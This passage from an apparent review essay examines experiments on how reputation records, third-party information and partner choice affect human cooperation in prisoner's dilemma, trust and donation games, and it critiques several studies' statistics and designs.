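The students who cooperated did most of the reporting. When public reports cost a point, cooperators reported 56% of the partners who had defected against them and 39% of those who had cooperated. Defectors reported fewer than 20% of either group. As long as cooperators were not too rare, most reports therefore described how someone had treated a cooperator. This may have made the record more useful, since Heller and Mohlin found that cooperation is easiest to sustain when players see only what their partner did to cooperators.

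Spite or a sense of duty probably accounts for some of these reports. In *Reputation Transmission without Benefit to the Reporter*, Kamei and Putterman (2015) gave players no material reason to report anyone, yet most cooperators paid to report a partner who had defected. In York, when a report cost a point and only the next partner saw it, cooperators reported 39% of defectors. However, these motives did not produce enough reports to support cooperation without a public record.

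Players who read reports can avoid helping defectors, and players who expect others to read reports about them may behave better. The second effect seems to have been important when reporting was free and only the next partner saw the report. Kamei and Nesterov estimate that under 3% of players in this condition cooperated only if a report showed that their partner had just done so, while 18% always cooperated, compared with 4% when nobody could report. Some of those who stopped cooperating after a bad experience may also have reacted to reports, so the share who used them may be higher than 3%. Reading mattered more when records were public, with 31% of players basing their choices on the record if reporting cost a point and 49% if it was free.

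Boero and colleagues found a similar difference between being judged and judging in a trust game, in which one player sends money, the experimenter triples it, and the other player decides how much to return. After ten rounds without ratings, the 40 students in one condition played 25 rounds in which senders could rate the people who returned money, and the next sender saw the latest rating. On average, senders sent 0.7 units more than before, out of 10, and the people being rated returned 2.1 units more for any given amount received. In the final round, when a good rating had no further use, returns fell by 5.5 units, so most of the improvement was probably strategic.

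But people also respond to a good record when they have nothing to gain. Bolton and colleagues describe a helping experiment in which Engelmann and Fischbacher let only half the players build a record at any time. Much of the helping was strategic, but players also rewarded helpful recipients when their own choice would not be recorded.

### Larger groups and pooled data

In a two-player game, a player can refuse to help a defector without harming anyone else. When a whole group shares the benefit of each contribution, a player who withholds hers to punish one defector also punishes the cooperators. In 2018 Duca and Nax pointed out that many experiments had shown scoring to sustain cooperation between pairs, but that none had tested it in larger groups. When they tested it, cooperation declined despite the scores.

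Evidence from pairs is easier to combine. To study inequality rather than cooperation, Tsvetkova collected data from nine experiments on repeated cooperation in groups of at least ten, including those by Bolton and colleagues, Seinen and Schram, and Stahl. Where partners changed at random, earnings were more equal when players could see each other's records than when they couldn't in seven of eight comparisons (p = 0.035 in a one-sided test). Cooperation and earnings were also more closely related with records in six of the eight, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.145).

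Players earn the same if they all cooperate or if they all defect, so more equal earnings are not evidence of more cooperation. Tsvetkova reports that records raised cooperation in the experiments she studied, but this is not true in general, since showing players only the last action did not raise helping in Bolton and colleagues' low-cost groups. She does not calculate an average effect on cooperation, and she warns that the size of such effects depends heavily on the stakes, the participants and how experimenters present the decision.

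Her method counts the direction of each difference and ignores its size. It also treats the eight comparisons as independent, although four of them come from Bolton and colleagues' experiment and share just two control conditions. She includes only groups of ten or more, which leaves out the groups of four in Osaka and the groups of six in which Corten and colleagues found no effect.

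## Experiments in fixed groups of six

Corten and colleagues tested the Raub and Weesie model in the laboratory. They recreated a situation found in university departments, where people deal repeatedly with the same few others and hear how those others treat each other.

### Two experiments with opposite tendencies

The 156 participants, almost all of them undergraduates at two American universities, played in 26 groups of six. Each group stayed together for 40 rounds. In every round, the computer matched each player with two of the other five, so a given pair met 16 times on average. Players chose separately whether to cooperate with each partner, so they could punish one without harming the other.

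Players in both conditions saw who had met whom, but only those in the embedded condition learned the outcomes of the other four games in the round. Everyone could look back at what they had seen. Players also received 30 points for each group member they did not meet in a round, regardless of their choices in the games, so a player earned 170 points per round if everyone cooperated and 130 if everyone defected. The extra points do not affect the theoretical prediction, but they make the benefit of cooperation look smaller.

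Experiment 1 took place at a private university, usually with a single group in the laboratory. Players could see who the other five were, but could not match them to the players on the screen, and they had already played five practice rounds with the same people. Corten and colleagues worried that this might have weakened the effect of information. In Experiment 2, at a public university, they always had two groups in the room and reshuffled the players between groups after the practice rounds.

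| Cooperation in embedded groups, compared with atomized groups | Experiment 1 (14 groups) | Experiment 2 (12 groups) | Both (26 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 to 35 | lower (p = .28) | higher (p = .20) | about the same (p = .82) |
| First encounter of each pair | lower (p = .22) | lower (p = .62) | lower (p = .40) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Corten and colleagues had expected more cooperation in embedded groups in both rows, because the model gives those groups a lower threshold. They considered the second row especially informative because mistakes and retaliation have had less time to build up when two players first meet.

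### What 26 groups can rule out

Experiment 2 might have found a significant effect with more groups. Corten and colleagues doubt this, partly because if players had cooperated more because they expected others to find out, they should also have cooperated more in first encounters, and they did not. This is a good argument against the Raub and Weesie model, but not against a stabilising effect, which would produce the pattern found in Experiment 2, where cooperation was higher on average but not in first encounters.

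Their second reason is a calculation of statistical power, the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size. They assumed that information raises cooperation by 19 percentage points and that cooperation rates within each condition have a standard deviation of 10 points. They read the 19-point difference off the figures of an earlier experiment. Under these assumptions, five groups per condition would be enough to detect the effect more than 80% of the time.

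The conclusion depends heavily on both assumptions. The standard deviation of 10 points is about right for Experiment 2, but it was closer to 16 in rounds 30 to 35 of Experiment 1. The table shows the power of a two-sided t-test with 13 groups per condition, the total across both experiments. The rank test that Corten and colleagues used has slightly less power.

| True effect of information | Power if the standard deviation is 10 points | Power if it is 15 points |
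|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 23% | 13% |
| 10 points | 69% | 37% |
| 19 points | over 99% | 87% |

The experiments would probably have detected an effect of 19 points, but they could easily have missed one of 5 or even 10. For comparison, in Kamei and Nesterov's experiment, a full public record raised cooperation by 8.5 points more than a report on the last action did. The paper's title, *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, is therefore too strong. The data show that third-party information had no large effect in these groups.

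### The experiment behind the 19 points

The assumed effect comes from *Experiments with Social Traps IV* (Rapoport, Diekmann and Franzen, 1995), which Corten and colleagues describe as the only other explicit test of the Raub and Weesie model. Players repeatedly met the other members of their group, and some saw how their current partner had chosen when paired with others.

Rapoport and colleagues studied "lock-in", which occurs when a pair settles into mutual cooperation or mutual defection, sometimes until the end of the game. They found prominent lock-in only among players who had information about their partners' other games. Since a pair can lock into either outcome, the information could have made some pairs cooperate more and others defect more without raising average cooperation.

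Corten has interpreted the experiment in two incompatible ways. In his doctoral thesis, *Co-evolution of Social Networks and Behavior in Social Dilemmas* (Corten, 2009), he cites it as an example of third-party information having negative effects. In the 2016 paper, he and his colleagues report that cooperation was higher with information, both on average and in the first round. They add that Rapoport and colleagues did not test for statistical significance or account for how choices within a group influence one another. The 19-point figure is therefore a weak basis for deciding how many groups an experiment needs.

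If the earlier result is real, differences in design might explain why Corten and colleagues did not replicate it:

- Rapoport and colleagues' players had one partner per round instead of two.
- They saw only what their partner had done to others. In the later experiments, embedded players also saw what those others had done to the partner, so they could tell retaliation from an unprovoked defection.
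- They had less information to process. By the end of the later experiments, the history available to embedded players covered 240 games, compared with 80 for atomized players.

Corten and colleagues suggest that players who can recognise retaliation punish defectors less, which would weaken the effect of information. But being able to excuse justified defections should also help cooperation, because it keeps one defection from setting off others. In Bolton and colleagues' helping game, donors who saw the context of a refusal helped more. The amount of information seems a more plausible obstacle. When two players met again, the screen also showed their previous choices with each other, which they could then change. This may have encouraged players to continue as before with each partner instead of looking up what the partner had done with others.

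### Why groups might drift apart

Corten and colleagues also consider explanations that do not depend on the details of their design. One is that a visible mistake sets off retaliation throughout the group, as trigger strategies imply. Another is that people learn from experience instead of looking ahead, so good experiences encourage cooperation and bad ones discourage it. News of other people's games spreads both effects. Under either explanation, embedded groups should differ more from one another towards the end of the game, even if they do not cooperate more on average.

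Corten had already derived this prediction from simulations, in a chapter of his thesis written with Karen Cook. The simulated populations had 30 players, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Players kept two estimates for each partner: the probability p that the partner cooperates after they have cooperated, and the probability q that the partner cooperates after they have defected. They then chose whichever of three courses promised the highest average payoff:

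- always cooperating, which earns 3p;
- always defecting, which earns 1 + 4q;
- alternating between the two, which earns (1 + 4p + 3q)/2.

Steady cooperation is Anna's best strategy among those considered only if p > 0.5 + 1.5q, where p is the probability that Ben cooperates after she cooperates and q is the probability that he cooperates after she defects. For example, if Ben returns 80% of Anna's cooperative moves, she cooperates steadily only if he cooperates after fewer than 20% of her defections. Players cooperate only with partners whose cooperation seems to depend on how the players treat them.

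In the model, reputation consists of other people's experiences with a partner, which players add to their own. This information counts for less the further it has travelled through the network. Players don't take their own reputation into account, so any effect of reputation comes from learning alone.

Without third-party information, each pair settles into steady cooperation or steady defection independently of the others. With perfect information, everyone connected to a player has the same beliefs about that player and treats them the same way. This can widen the spread in cooperation between groups of six, even if cooperation and defection are equally likely and average cooperation is therefore always 50%.

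| What is decided independently | Number of independent outcomes | Standard deviation between groups |
|---|---|---|
| How each pair plays | 15 | 13 points |
| How the others treat each player | 6 | 20 points |
| How the whole group plays | 1 | 50 points |

In the simulations with fixed networks, the results depended mostly on the players' initial beliefs. When these beliefs were random, almost nobody cooperated in the end. When players began by strongly expecting their partners to reciprocate, cooperation was high. Between these two cases, stronger reputation effects widened the range of outcomes, with more cooperation in some populations and less in others.

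The exception was the most optimistic populations, where strong reputation effects narrowed the range of outcomes, especially in dense networks, and helped to maintain high cooperation. This resembles the claim that reputation stabilises cooperation, but in the model it does so only where players already have high expectations of each other. In less optimistic populations, reputational information could stabilise defection.

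### The spread between the experimental groups

Corten and colleagues tested the prediction by comparing the groups' cooperation rates in rounds 30 to 35. They write that the rates varied more between groups in the embedded condition, and that this difference was significant in Experiment 2 (p = .05) but not in Experiment 1 (p = .21). However, the accompanying table in the PubMed Central copy shows more variation in the atomized condition in both experiments.

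The column headings have probably been swapped. A one-sided test on the table's standard deviations reproduces both p-values only if the larger standard deviations belong to the embedded groups. With the headings as they stand, the same test would give p-values of about .95 and .79. Swapping the headings also makes the averages match the text, which describes embedded groups as slightly less cooperative in Experiment 1 and more cooperative in Experiment 2, though that description covers rounds 1 to 35. Corten (2016) has published the raw data in *Two experiments on cooperation and reputation in networks*, and they could show whether the headings were swapped. The table below gives the figures with the headings swapped.

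| Rounds 30 to 35 | Atomized: average | Atomized: standard deviation | Embedded: average | Embedded: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 50.6% | 13.1 points | 50.2% | 18.7 points |
| Experiment 2 | 27.8% | 6.0 points | 35.4% | 13.3 points |

The evidence for a wider spread is weak even on this reading. Corten and colleagues attribute the difference in Experiment 1 to a single unusual group. In Experiment 2, a two-sided test would give a p-value of about .10, and estimates of spread from six groups per condition are very imprecise. The prediction at least predates the data, since the simulations appeared in 2009 and the first experiment took place in 2011. But the experiments were designed to compare averages, and a convincing test of differences in spread would need many more groups.

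Average cooperation differed more between the two universities than between the two conditions. Late in the game, groups at the private university cooperated about 19 points more than those at the public one. The experiments differed in their participants, how well players knew who was in their group, and whether groups were reshuffled after practice, so we cannot tell what caused the gap.

### No clear sign of stabilisation

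These results count against the view that reputation promotes cooperation, at least when players can already reciprocate directly. Making everyone's actions visible did not raise cooperation in first encounters and made almost no difference over the first 35 rounds as a whole. If the prospect of being seen by third parties gave people a strong reason to cooperate, cooperation should have risen on at least one of these measures.

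The results also do not show that reputation stabilises cooperation. If it did, cooperation would decline less in embedded groups, and the gap between the conditions would be largest late in the game. In the corrected figures for rounds 30 to 35, cooperation was about 3 points higher in embedded groups after adjusting for the difference between the universities, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 points lower to 15 points higher. Reputation may therefore have a moderate stabilising effect or none. Corten and colleagues did not test whether cooperation declined at different rates.

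At the private university, atomized groups still cooperated half the time after 30 rounds. They evidently did not need to know about other people's games to keep cooperation from collapsing. But players knew how each partner had treated them, so the experiments cannot show whether cooperation needs some kind of record to survive.

### Learning from others and being seen by them

In the prisoner's dilemma, it is hard to tell whether players cooperate because they have learned whom to trust or because others are watching. The trust game makes the two easier to separate because one player decides whether to trust and the other decides whether to honour that trust.

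Buskens, Raub and van der Veer (2010), in *Trust in triads*, had two players deal repeatedly with the same third player, as two buyers might deal with one seller. An earlier talk on the experiment, *Embedded Trust* (Buskens, Raub and van der Veer, 2008), gives the details. The 72 participants, mostly students, played three games of 15 rounds, taking a different role in each game. In every round, the first buyer dealt with the seller, and then the second did. If a buyer did not trust the seller, both earned 10 points. If the buyer trusted the seller, both earned 20 if the seller was honest, but a dishonest seller earned 40 and the buyer nothing.

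In half of the games, each buyer also saw how the seller treated the other buyer. Cheating immediately earned the seller 20 extra points. If the cheated buyer then refused to trust the seller, the seller earned 10 fewer points in each later round, or 20 fewer if both buyers refused.

Buyers trusted the seller more after the seller had been honest with them, or after they saw the seller be honest with the other buyer. They trusted the seller less after either kind of cheating. Sellers were honest more often when both buyers could see what they did. At the end, sellers' honesty fell more sharply towards the second buyer, who had fewer chances to retaliate.

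Yet buyers did not trust sellers more just because the other buyer was watching. They responded to the seller's past behaviour but apparently did not expect sellers to behave better under observation, even though sellers did. Buskens and colleagues suggest that this expectation takes one more step of reasoning than sellers need, because buyers have to realise that sellers will realise that cheating will lose them future trust. In support, they found some evidence that buyers who had already played as sellers responded more to whether the other buyer was watching.

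Corten and colleagues cite this experiment as showing strong learning effects on trust and much weaker effects of anticipation. That is true of the buyers, but the sellers' behaviour is evidence that people do act differently when third parties can see them. Each player in a prisoner's dilemma is in the position of both buyer and seller. Anna may know that defecting will damage her reputation, but if she cooperates and Ben defects, she earns nothing. To cooperate in their first encounter, she must also expect Ben to worry about his own reputation. If people rarely think that far ahead, this could explain why information made sellers more honest but did not make first encounters in the groups of six more cooperative.

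Later work by some of the same researchers points to direct reciprocity as a further reason for the null result. *Cooperation and Reputation in Dynamic Networks* (Corten, Cook and colleagues, 2014) reports a follow-up experiment that also varied whether players could choose their partners, and again found limited evidence for reputation effects. *Network Control Effects on Trust* (Volker, Buskens and Raub, 2025) reanalysed data from a range of experiments on two-person dilemmas, including trust games, to test whether people trust or cooperate more when third parties can punish misconduct. Together, the experiments strongly supported this, but the support was weaker and less consistent where the same pairs also met repeatedly, as they did in the groups of six.

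## Experiments in which players choose their partners

In the groups of six, players could not leave a defector or refuse to deal with one. If players can do both, someone with a bad record may lose partners as well as cooperation.

Most experiments on partner choice place between 12 and 25 people in a dynamic network, where people who share a tie play the prisoner's dilemma with each other in every round. Between rounds, either player can cut a tie, but forming a new one usually requires both to agree. In most of these experiments, players must also choose a single action for all their partners, so the only way to punish just one partner is to cut the tie with them.

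### Two early results

In *Dynamic social networks promote cooperation in experiments with humans* (2011), Rand, Arbesman and Christakis gave players chances to make or break ties with randomly chosen people, whose last action they could see. When these chances came often, cooperation stayed at about 60% throughout.

Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, let players choose whom to approach or leave. Groups of 24 played online for 12 rounds and knew the number of rounds. The payoffs were T = 7, R = 4, P = 1 and S = −1. Everyone began with five partners and could see what each member of the group had done in up to five previous rounds. Some networks stayed fixed. In the others, players could make one, three or five changes to their partners after every round, every third round or every sixth.

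In Wang and colleagues' experiment, cooperation started significantly higher when players could change ties at least every third round than in fixed networks. It stayed between 80 and 100%, then collapsed as the end approached, while in fixed networks it declined over the course of the game. Nobody had a record in round 1, so the higher starting level must come from the prospect of changing partners or from what people had learned in earlier games. Wang and colleagues conclude that cooperation was "promoted, but not sustained". This is the opposite of the claim that reputation stabilises cooperation without raising it, though people who know when a game ends tend to stop cooperating near the end anyway.

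In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, players rarely punished defectors by leaving them. Only 10% of all changes to ties were cuts, and when players could make changes after every round, cooperators accepted about 40% of defectors' proposals. A cooperator lost 1 point per round from a tie to a defector but earned 4 from a new tie to a cooperator, so players used their limited changes to add partners. Wang and colleagues then increased the loss from cooperating with a defector to 5 points and made each player lose 1 point for mutual defection. With these payoffs, cooperators did cut their ties to defectors, and cooperation was higher and lasted longer.

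Neither study varied what players could see about each other, so neither shows whether partner choice would have worked without records.

### Removing the record

*Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups* (Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 243 students in Madrid. They played 25 rounds in groups of 17 to 25, without knowing how many rounds there would be. Everyone began with four partners and, after each round, could cut any of their ties and propose up to five new ones. Depending on the condition, players saw the last one, three or five actions of everyone in the group, or no record at all. Without a record, they knew how many of their partners had cooperated but not which ones.

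Each group played two games. Five groups played one game with no record of past actions and one with a record of a single past action. Six other groups played one game with a record of three past actions and one with a record of five. That makes 22 games, which is also the number Tsvetkova gives, but the paper reports 24.

| Past actions shown | Course of cooperation | Average | Share of possible ties at the end | Ties cut per player per round |
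|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | from about 50% to about 20% | 23.9% | 85% | 1.15 |
| One | steady at about 50% | 49.2% | 61% | 1.61 |
| Three | steady at about 60% | 57.6% | 61% | 0.88 |
| Five | steady at about 60% | 58.8% | 61% | 0.84 |

The first two rows come from the same people. Seeing everyone's last action made little difference to how much they cooperated at first, but it prevented the decline and so doubled average cooperation. No experiment has come closer to showing a purely stabilising effect. Without records, cooperation fell quickly. If it had fallen evenly from 50% to 20% over the whole game, it would have averaged 35%, but it averaged 23.9%. If it fell steadily and then levelled off at 20%, that average implies the decline was over by about the seventh round.

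Showing players one past action raised average cooperation by 25 percentage points, showing three raised it by another 8, and showing five raised it by 1 more. Cuesta and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between three actions and five. Even the 8-point gap between one action and three may be due to chance, because different people played these conditions, some months apart. The paper's error margins of about 1 point are calculated as if every choice were independent, but members of a group influence one another. If group averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of five groups would typically differ from the average of six by about 6 points by chance alone.

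In the condition without records, players also could not tell which of their own partners had defected, so they could neither respond in kind nor identify which partner to leave. The comparison therefore combines the effect of third-party information with the effect of knowing how one's own partners had behaved. The 2018 dispute between Cuesta et al. and Melamed, Harrell and Simpson centred on this distinction.

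### Cutting ties as punishment

The payoffs in Madrid were T = 10, R = 7 and P = S = 0. Theorists call this a weak prisoner's dilemma, because defecting against a defector earns no more than cooperating with one. A tie to a defector could not lower a player's payoff, so players without records did best to accept every tie they could get, which explains why their networks became so dense.

Choosing partners let players with records punish defectors without losing points that round. If Ben defects, Anna earns nothing from him that round whatever she does, so by leaving him she gives up only what he might have given her later. With ten cooperating partners, Ben earns 100 points by defecting instead of 70 by cooperating, a gain of 30. Each cooperating partner who then leaves reduces his earnings by at least 7 points per round, so losing five of them for one round, or one of them for five rounds,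 wipes out the gain.

Cuesta and colleagues suggest that the weak dilemma also explains why their players cooperated less than those of Wang and colleagues. In a true prisoner's dilemma, cooperators lose points to defectors and have to cut ties to protect themselves, which gives everyone a stronger reason to cooperate. Wang and colleagues' data support this only in part. Cooperators cut more ties when they lost 5 points to a defector, but they seldom cut ties when they lost 1 point, and cooperation still reached 80 to 100%. Other differences, such as the known end of the game and the online participants, could matter as much as the payoffs.

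To find out how players judged a record, Cuesta and colleagues looked at whose proposals they accepted. Two features predicted this well: the last action, and the share of cooperative actions in the whole record. The paper combines them in a single score:

reputation = w × last action + (1 − w) × share of cooperative actions,

where the last action counts as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. The estimated weight w was 0.28 when players saw three actions and 0.165 when they saw five.

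The second estimate follows almost directly from one comparison. Players were about equally likely to accept someone who had cooperated in three of the first four rounds and defected in the fifth as someone who had cooperated in one of the first four and again in the fifth. The first person's score is (1 − w) × 3/5 and the second's is w + (1 − w) × 2/5, which are equal if w is 1/6.

The last action is also part of the share, so it counts for more than w. The table shows what happens to a player with a perfect record who defects once.

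| Past actions shown | Score before | Score after one defection |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 0.48 |
| Five | 1 | 0.67 |

This may be why players who saw only one action cut almost twice as many ties as those who saw three or five. Cuesta and colleagues write that players break more ties when records are longer, but their figures show this only when the record goes from no actions to one.

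Players also used longer records to get away with an occasional defection. When the record showed three actions, most players had cooperated in two of them, and when it showed five, most had cooperated in two to four. Hardly anyone cooperated more than ten times in a row. The steady 60% cooperation rate was therefore an average over people who kept switching between cooperation and defection, rather than the result of a fixed group of cooperators.

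### Whose record players see

In *The effects of reputational and social knowledge on cooperation*, Gallo and Yan (2015) varied whose actions players could see rather than how many. The 364 players, all in the United States, played online in groups of 13 for 13 rounds, with seven groups in each of four conditions (Yan, 2014, *A Computational Game-Theoretic Study of Reputation*). Players always saw the last five actions of their current partners. In two conditions they also saw those of everyone else in the group. One of these two conditions, and one of the other two, also included a map of all the ties in the group.

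The payoffs gave players more reason to be selective than the payoffs in Madrid did. *Cooperation in networks* (Gallo, 2019) reports that two defectors both lost points, and that a cooperator who met a defector lost the same number of points as the defector gained.

The University of Cambridge reported that cooperation in one experiment was almost twice as high when players saw everyone's record as when they saw only their partners'. *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure* (Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini, 2016) describes cooperation as staying at about 50 to 60% for the whole game in the first condition and about 30% in the second. If this also holds for the opening rounds, wider information raised the starting level and had little effect on the trend. Tsvetkova likewise cites the experiment as evidence that people who expect to acquire a reputation cooperate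 more from the start. The abstract, however, describes knowledge of everyone's record as "crucial to sustaining" cooperation, which suggests that this knowledge slowed a decline.

The published tests cannot settle this because they leave out the first five rounds. For the remaining rounds, Gallo compares players who saw everyone's record, with or without a map, to players who saw only their partners' records and had no map. The p-values are 0.032 without the map and 0.036 with it. Yan's thesis gives 0.047 and 0.013 for the same two comparisons. The evidence for a higher level of cooperation is reasonably good, but it comes from seven groups per condition.

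The next table puts these results beside the earlier ones. The experiments differ in payoffs and participants, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Experiment | What players saw | Course of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Cuesta and colleagues | no records | from about 50% to about 20% |
| Gallo and Yan | five actions, partners only | about 30% |
| Cuesta and colleagues | one action, everyone | about 50% |
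| Gallo and Yan | five actions, everyone | 50 to 60% |
| Cuesta and colleagues | five actions, everyone | about 60% |
| Wang and colleagues | up to five actions, everyone | 80 to 100%, then a collapse |

The claim that the amount of reputation hardly matters is therefore true of how long each record is, but not of how many people's records a player can see. The Madrid experiment could not show this, because players saw either everyone's actions or nobody's. If Anna sees only her partners' records, she can leave Ben when he defects, but she cannot tell whom to approach instead, and Ben can start again with people who know nothing about him.

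Other evidence suggests that players need to know about people they might play with next. In *Know Thy Neighbor* (2014), Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues studied players who could learn a potential partner's last action. When this information was free, cooperation reached 80 to 90%. When players had to pay for it, cooperation ended between 40 and 60%.

The map of ties had no effect on the overall level of cooperation, but when players could also see everyone's records, cooperators separated themselves more clearly from defectors. Gallo and Yan used an algorithm to divide each network into communities with many ties inside them and few between them. When players had both kinds of information, cooperation was 37% higher in the largest community than in the second largest (p = 0.025). Members of the largest community cut more ties, and members of the second largest lost more ties. The largest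 community was not more cooperative than the second largest in any other condition.

### Records that mislead

In these experiments the records were accurate. *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks* (Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 384 students in Singapore played in groups of 12 for at least 25 rounds. In half of the groups, every choice had a 15% chance of being reversed. Other players saw only the resulting action, which also determined payoffs. The experiment also varied how many of the 66 pairs in a group could form or cut a tie in each round.

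Gallo and colleagues measured cooperation as the share of all 66 pairs who had a tie and both meant to cooperate. This gives much lower figures than the share of cooperative choices. If six of the 12 players cooperated and every pair had a tie, only 15 pairs, or 23%, would count.

| Pairs able to change their tie per round | Without errors | With errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 66 | 25.5% | 14.4% | 0.003 |
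| 33 of 66 | 28.5% | 19.8% | 0.024 |

Cooperation in round 1 did not differ significantly between conditions, even though players knew about the errors in advance. Unreliable records thus lowered cooperation only in later rounds, as one would expect if reliable records mainly stabilise cooperation.

Part of the reason is that errors made players more lenient. When ties could change quickly, players were significantly more likely to keep a partner, or approach someone, who had cooperated at most once in the last five rounds. They may have wanted to give unlucky cooperators a second chance. Someone who always means to cooperate succeeds in all five rounds only 44% of the time, but ends up with at most one cooperative action in just 0.2% of cases. Most of those who benefited from this leniency had therefore chosen to defect. Players also became less likely to respond to defection with defection.

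More frequent chances to change ties did not significantly raise cooperation (p = 0.345 without errors in the records and 0.071 with them). Gallo and colleagues say they could not replicate the strong effect found by Rand and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, and they rank the speed of change well below the reliability of records. The evidence for this ranking is weak. The paper calls its measures of variation standard errors, but they fit its p-values only if they are standard deviations. If they are, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of faster change, without errors in the records, runs from about 5 points lower to 11 points higher, so an effect as large as that of unreliable records is still possible.

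Deliberate deception had much less effect on cooperation. Antonioni and colleagues had 140 students in Lausanne play in groups of 20 for 30 rounds, with the same payoffs as in Madrid. Players saw how many times each partner had cooperated in the last five rounds, but not in which order. In some groups, they could spend 4 points to raise their own displayed count by one for a single round. Everyone knew that others could do this.

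Cooperation started at about 60% and ended at about 50%, and the groups with fake reputations did not differ significantly from those without. About 60% of the players who could cheat did so rarely or never. The rest cooperated less and bought just enough to display a count of about three, which protected them from losing partners. This was a good investment, since a defector earned 10 points from a single cooperating partner. Cheaters earned more than honest players, and inequality rose, with a Gini coefficient of 0.37 compared with 0.27 when cheating was impossible. (The coefficient is 0 if everyone earns the same and 1 if one person earns everything.)

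Antonioni and colleagues did not include groups without reputation, so their experiment cannot show how much the displayed counts contributed to cooperation. They also could not rule out a later decline in cooperation. In *Cooperation on dynamic networks within an uncertain reputation environment*, Lozano, Antonioni and colleagues extended the game to 100 rounds in a simulation and found stable cooperation. But they had tuned the simulated players to reproduce the experiment, so this is weak evidence about what real players would do.

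The two kinds of false information harm different people, which may explain why one lowered cooperation and the other did not. The errors in Singapore gave cooperators bad records, which reduced what they gained by cooperating. In Lausanne, honest cooperators' records never understated their cooperation, and defectors had to pay to improve theirs.

### When a rating decides who is chosen

In a long game, it is hard to tell whether players cooperate to attract partners or because their partners cooperate. Capraro, Giardini and colleagues avoided this problem in *Partner selection supported by opaque reputation promotes cooperative behavior* by using one-round games. Each online participant could keep 10 cents or give it up so that the other player received 20.

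Participants who learned beforehand that the other player would rate their choice with one to five stars cooperated no more than participants who were not rated (p = 0.749). In a second study, participants also learned that the experimenters would use the ratings to invite people to a well-paid task, and cooperation still did not rise.

In a third study, participants first played an ordinary game. Before the second game, they learned that one person would rate their choice and another would then pick a partner for a further game from a list of five people with different ratings. For the first game, some participants had chosen their partner from a similar list, while others had been paired at random.

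| Partner in the first game | Cooperation in the first game | Cooperation in the second game | Defectors who switched | Cooperators who switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 55 of 104 (53%) | 72 of 104 (69%) | 20 of 49 | 3 of 55 |
| Chosen by the participant | 69 of 122 (57%) | 85 of 122 (70%) | 16 of 53 | 0 of 69 |

The increase of 13 to 16 points is evidence that reputation can raise the starting level of cooperation, because the participants had not yet received a rating when they chose. Selfish calculation could explain the increase. Cooperators received 4.9 stars on average, and 75% of people who could choose a partner picked the one with five stars. Those people cooperated 63% of the time, so someone who defected against them in the extra game could expect about 23 cents. A 75% chance of being picked was therefore worth about 17 cents, more than the 10 cents that cooperation cost,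 though the participants did not know these figures.

Capraro and colleagues conclude that reputation works only if it affects who gets chosen. But in their first study, the rating went only to a partner whom the participant would never meet again. By the definition used here, that rating was not a reputation, so its lack of effect is unsurprising. The third study changed two things at once, because a possible future partner would see the rating and could also refuse to play. Separating their effects would require another condition in which the future partner saw the rating but could not refuse. The study also had no group that simply played twice, but cooperation usually falls with repetition, so practice is unlikely to explain the increase.

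The further game never took place. Capraro and colleagues argue that participants who suspected this would have responded less, so the true effect may be larger.

### Information, exclusion and sorting

A visible record can support cooperation in several ways when players choose their partners. Anna can learn from Ben's record that he is likely to cooperate, and Ben may cooperate for fear of losing partners. Records can also help cooperators find each other, so that people who return cooperation rarely face defection. Showing records allows all these effects at once, and the Madrid experiment prevented them all by hiding even the partners' individual actions.

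Fear of exclusion should raise cooperation in round 1 and stop doing so when no rounds remain, whereas sorting takes several rounds to develop. Wang and colleagues' results look more like the effect of fear. When players could make three or five changes after every round, almost everyone had a tie to everyone else by round 4, so cooperators could hardly have been playing mainly with each other. Yet cooperation stayed high until near the end. Gallo and Yan's map of ties separated cooperators from defectors without raising average cooperation, which also suggests that sorting is not the main cause. But Wang and colleagues' players rarely carried out the threat of exclusion, so many of them may have cooperated simply because they could see others doing so.

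Varying records and partner choice independently would help separate their effects, but only one of the experiments that Tsvetkova reanalysed did this. In 2014 Corten and colleagues presented another experiment on the effects of both. They point out that information about others and the freedom to leave can each promote cooperation, but many social situations involve both. The two need not reinforce each other. A bad reputation does more harm when others can refuse to deal with the person who has it, but people who can leave a defector after one bad round have less need of a warning.

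Even an experiment of this kind would not separate the effect of fearing exclusion from the effect of sorting, because players who can leave a defector can also gather with cooperators. To separate them, an experimenter could have a computer group players by their records without telling them the rule. Cooperators would then meet mostly cooperators, but nobody would have a reason to fear exclusion. If cooperation stayed as high as it does when players choose their own partners, sorting would be enough to explain it.

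## The 2018 exchange over what counts as no reputation

Most experiments on partner choice show players the records of people they might link to, which makes it hard to tell whether players cooperate because of the records or because they can change partners. Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018) tried to separate the two explanations in *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* and concluded that only the ability to change partners matters. Two months later, Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro, Moreno and Sánchez objected that the players had reputational information all along.

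### The experiment and its results

Melamed and colleagues recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Crane (2018), in *Want people to work together?*, reports that about 25 people played each 16-round game, each starting with 1,000 units worth one dollar. To cooperate, a player paid 50 units and their partner received 100. This is a donation game with payoffs T = 100, R = 50, P = 0 and S = −50, and it has the same benefit-to-cost ratio as in Corten and colleagues' groups of six.

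Everyone began with four partners on average. In some networks the ties were random, while in others they were clustered, so that a player's partners were often partners of each other. Static networks stayed as they were. In dynamic networks, each round had four steps:

1. Players chose whether to cooperate.
2. They could cut a tie.
3. They could propose a new one.
4. They accepted or declined the proposals they had received.

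The reputation condition affected only steps 3 and 4. In the local and global reputation conditions, players had reputational information about possible new partners. In the "no reputation" condition they knew nothing about them, which Melamed and colleagues compare to replacing a partner at random.

| Network | Cooperation |
|---|---|
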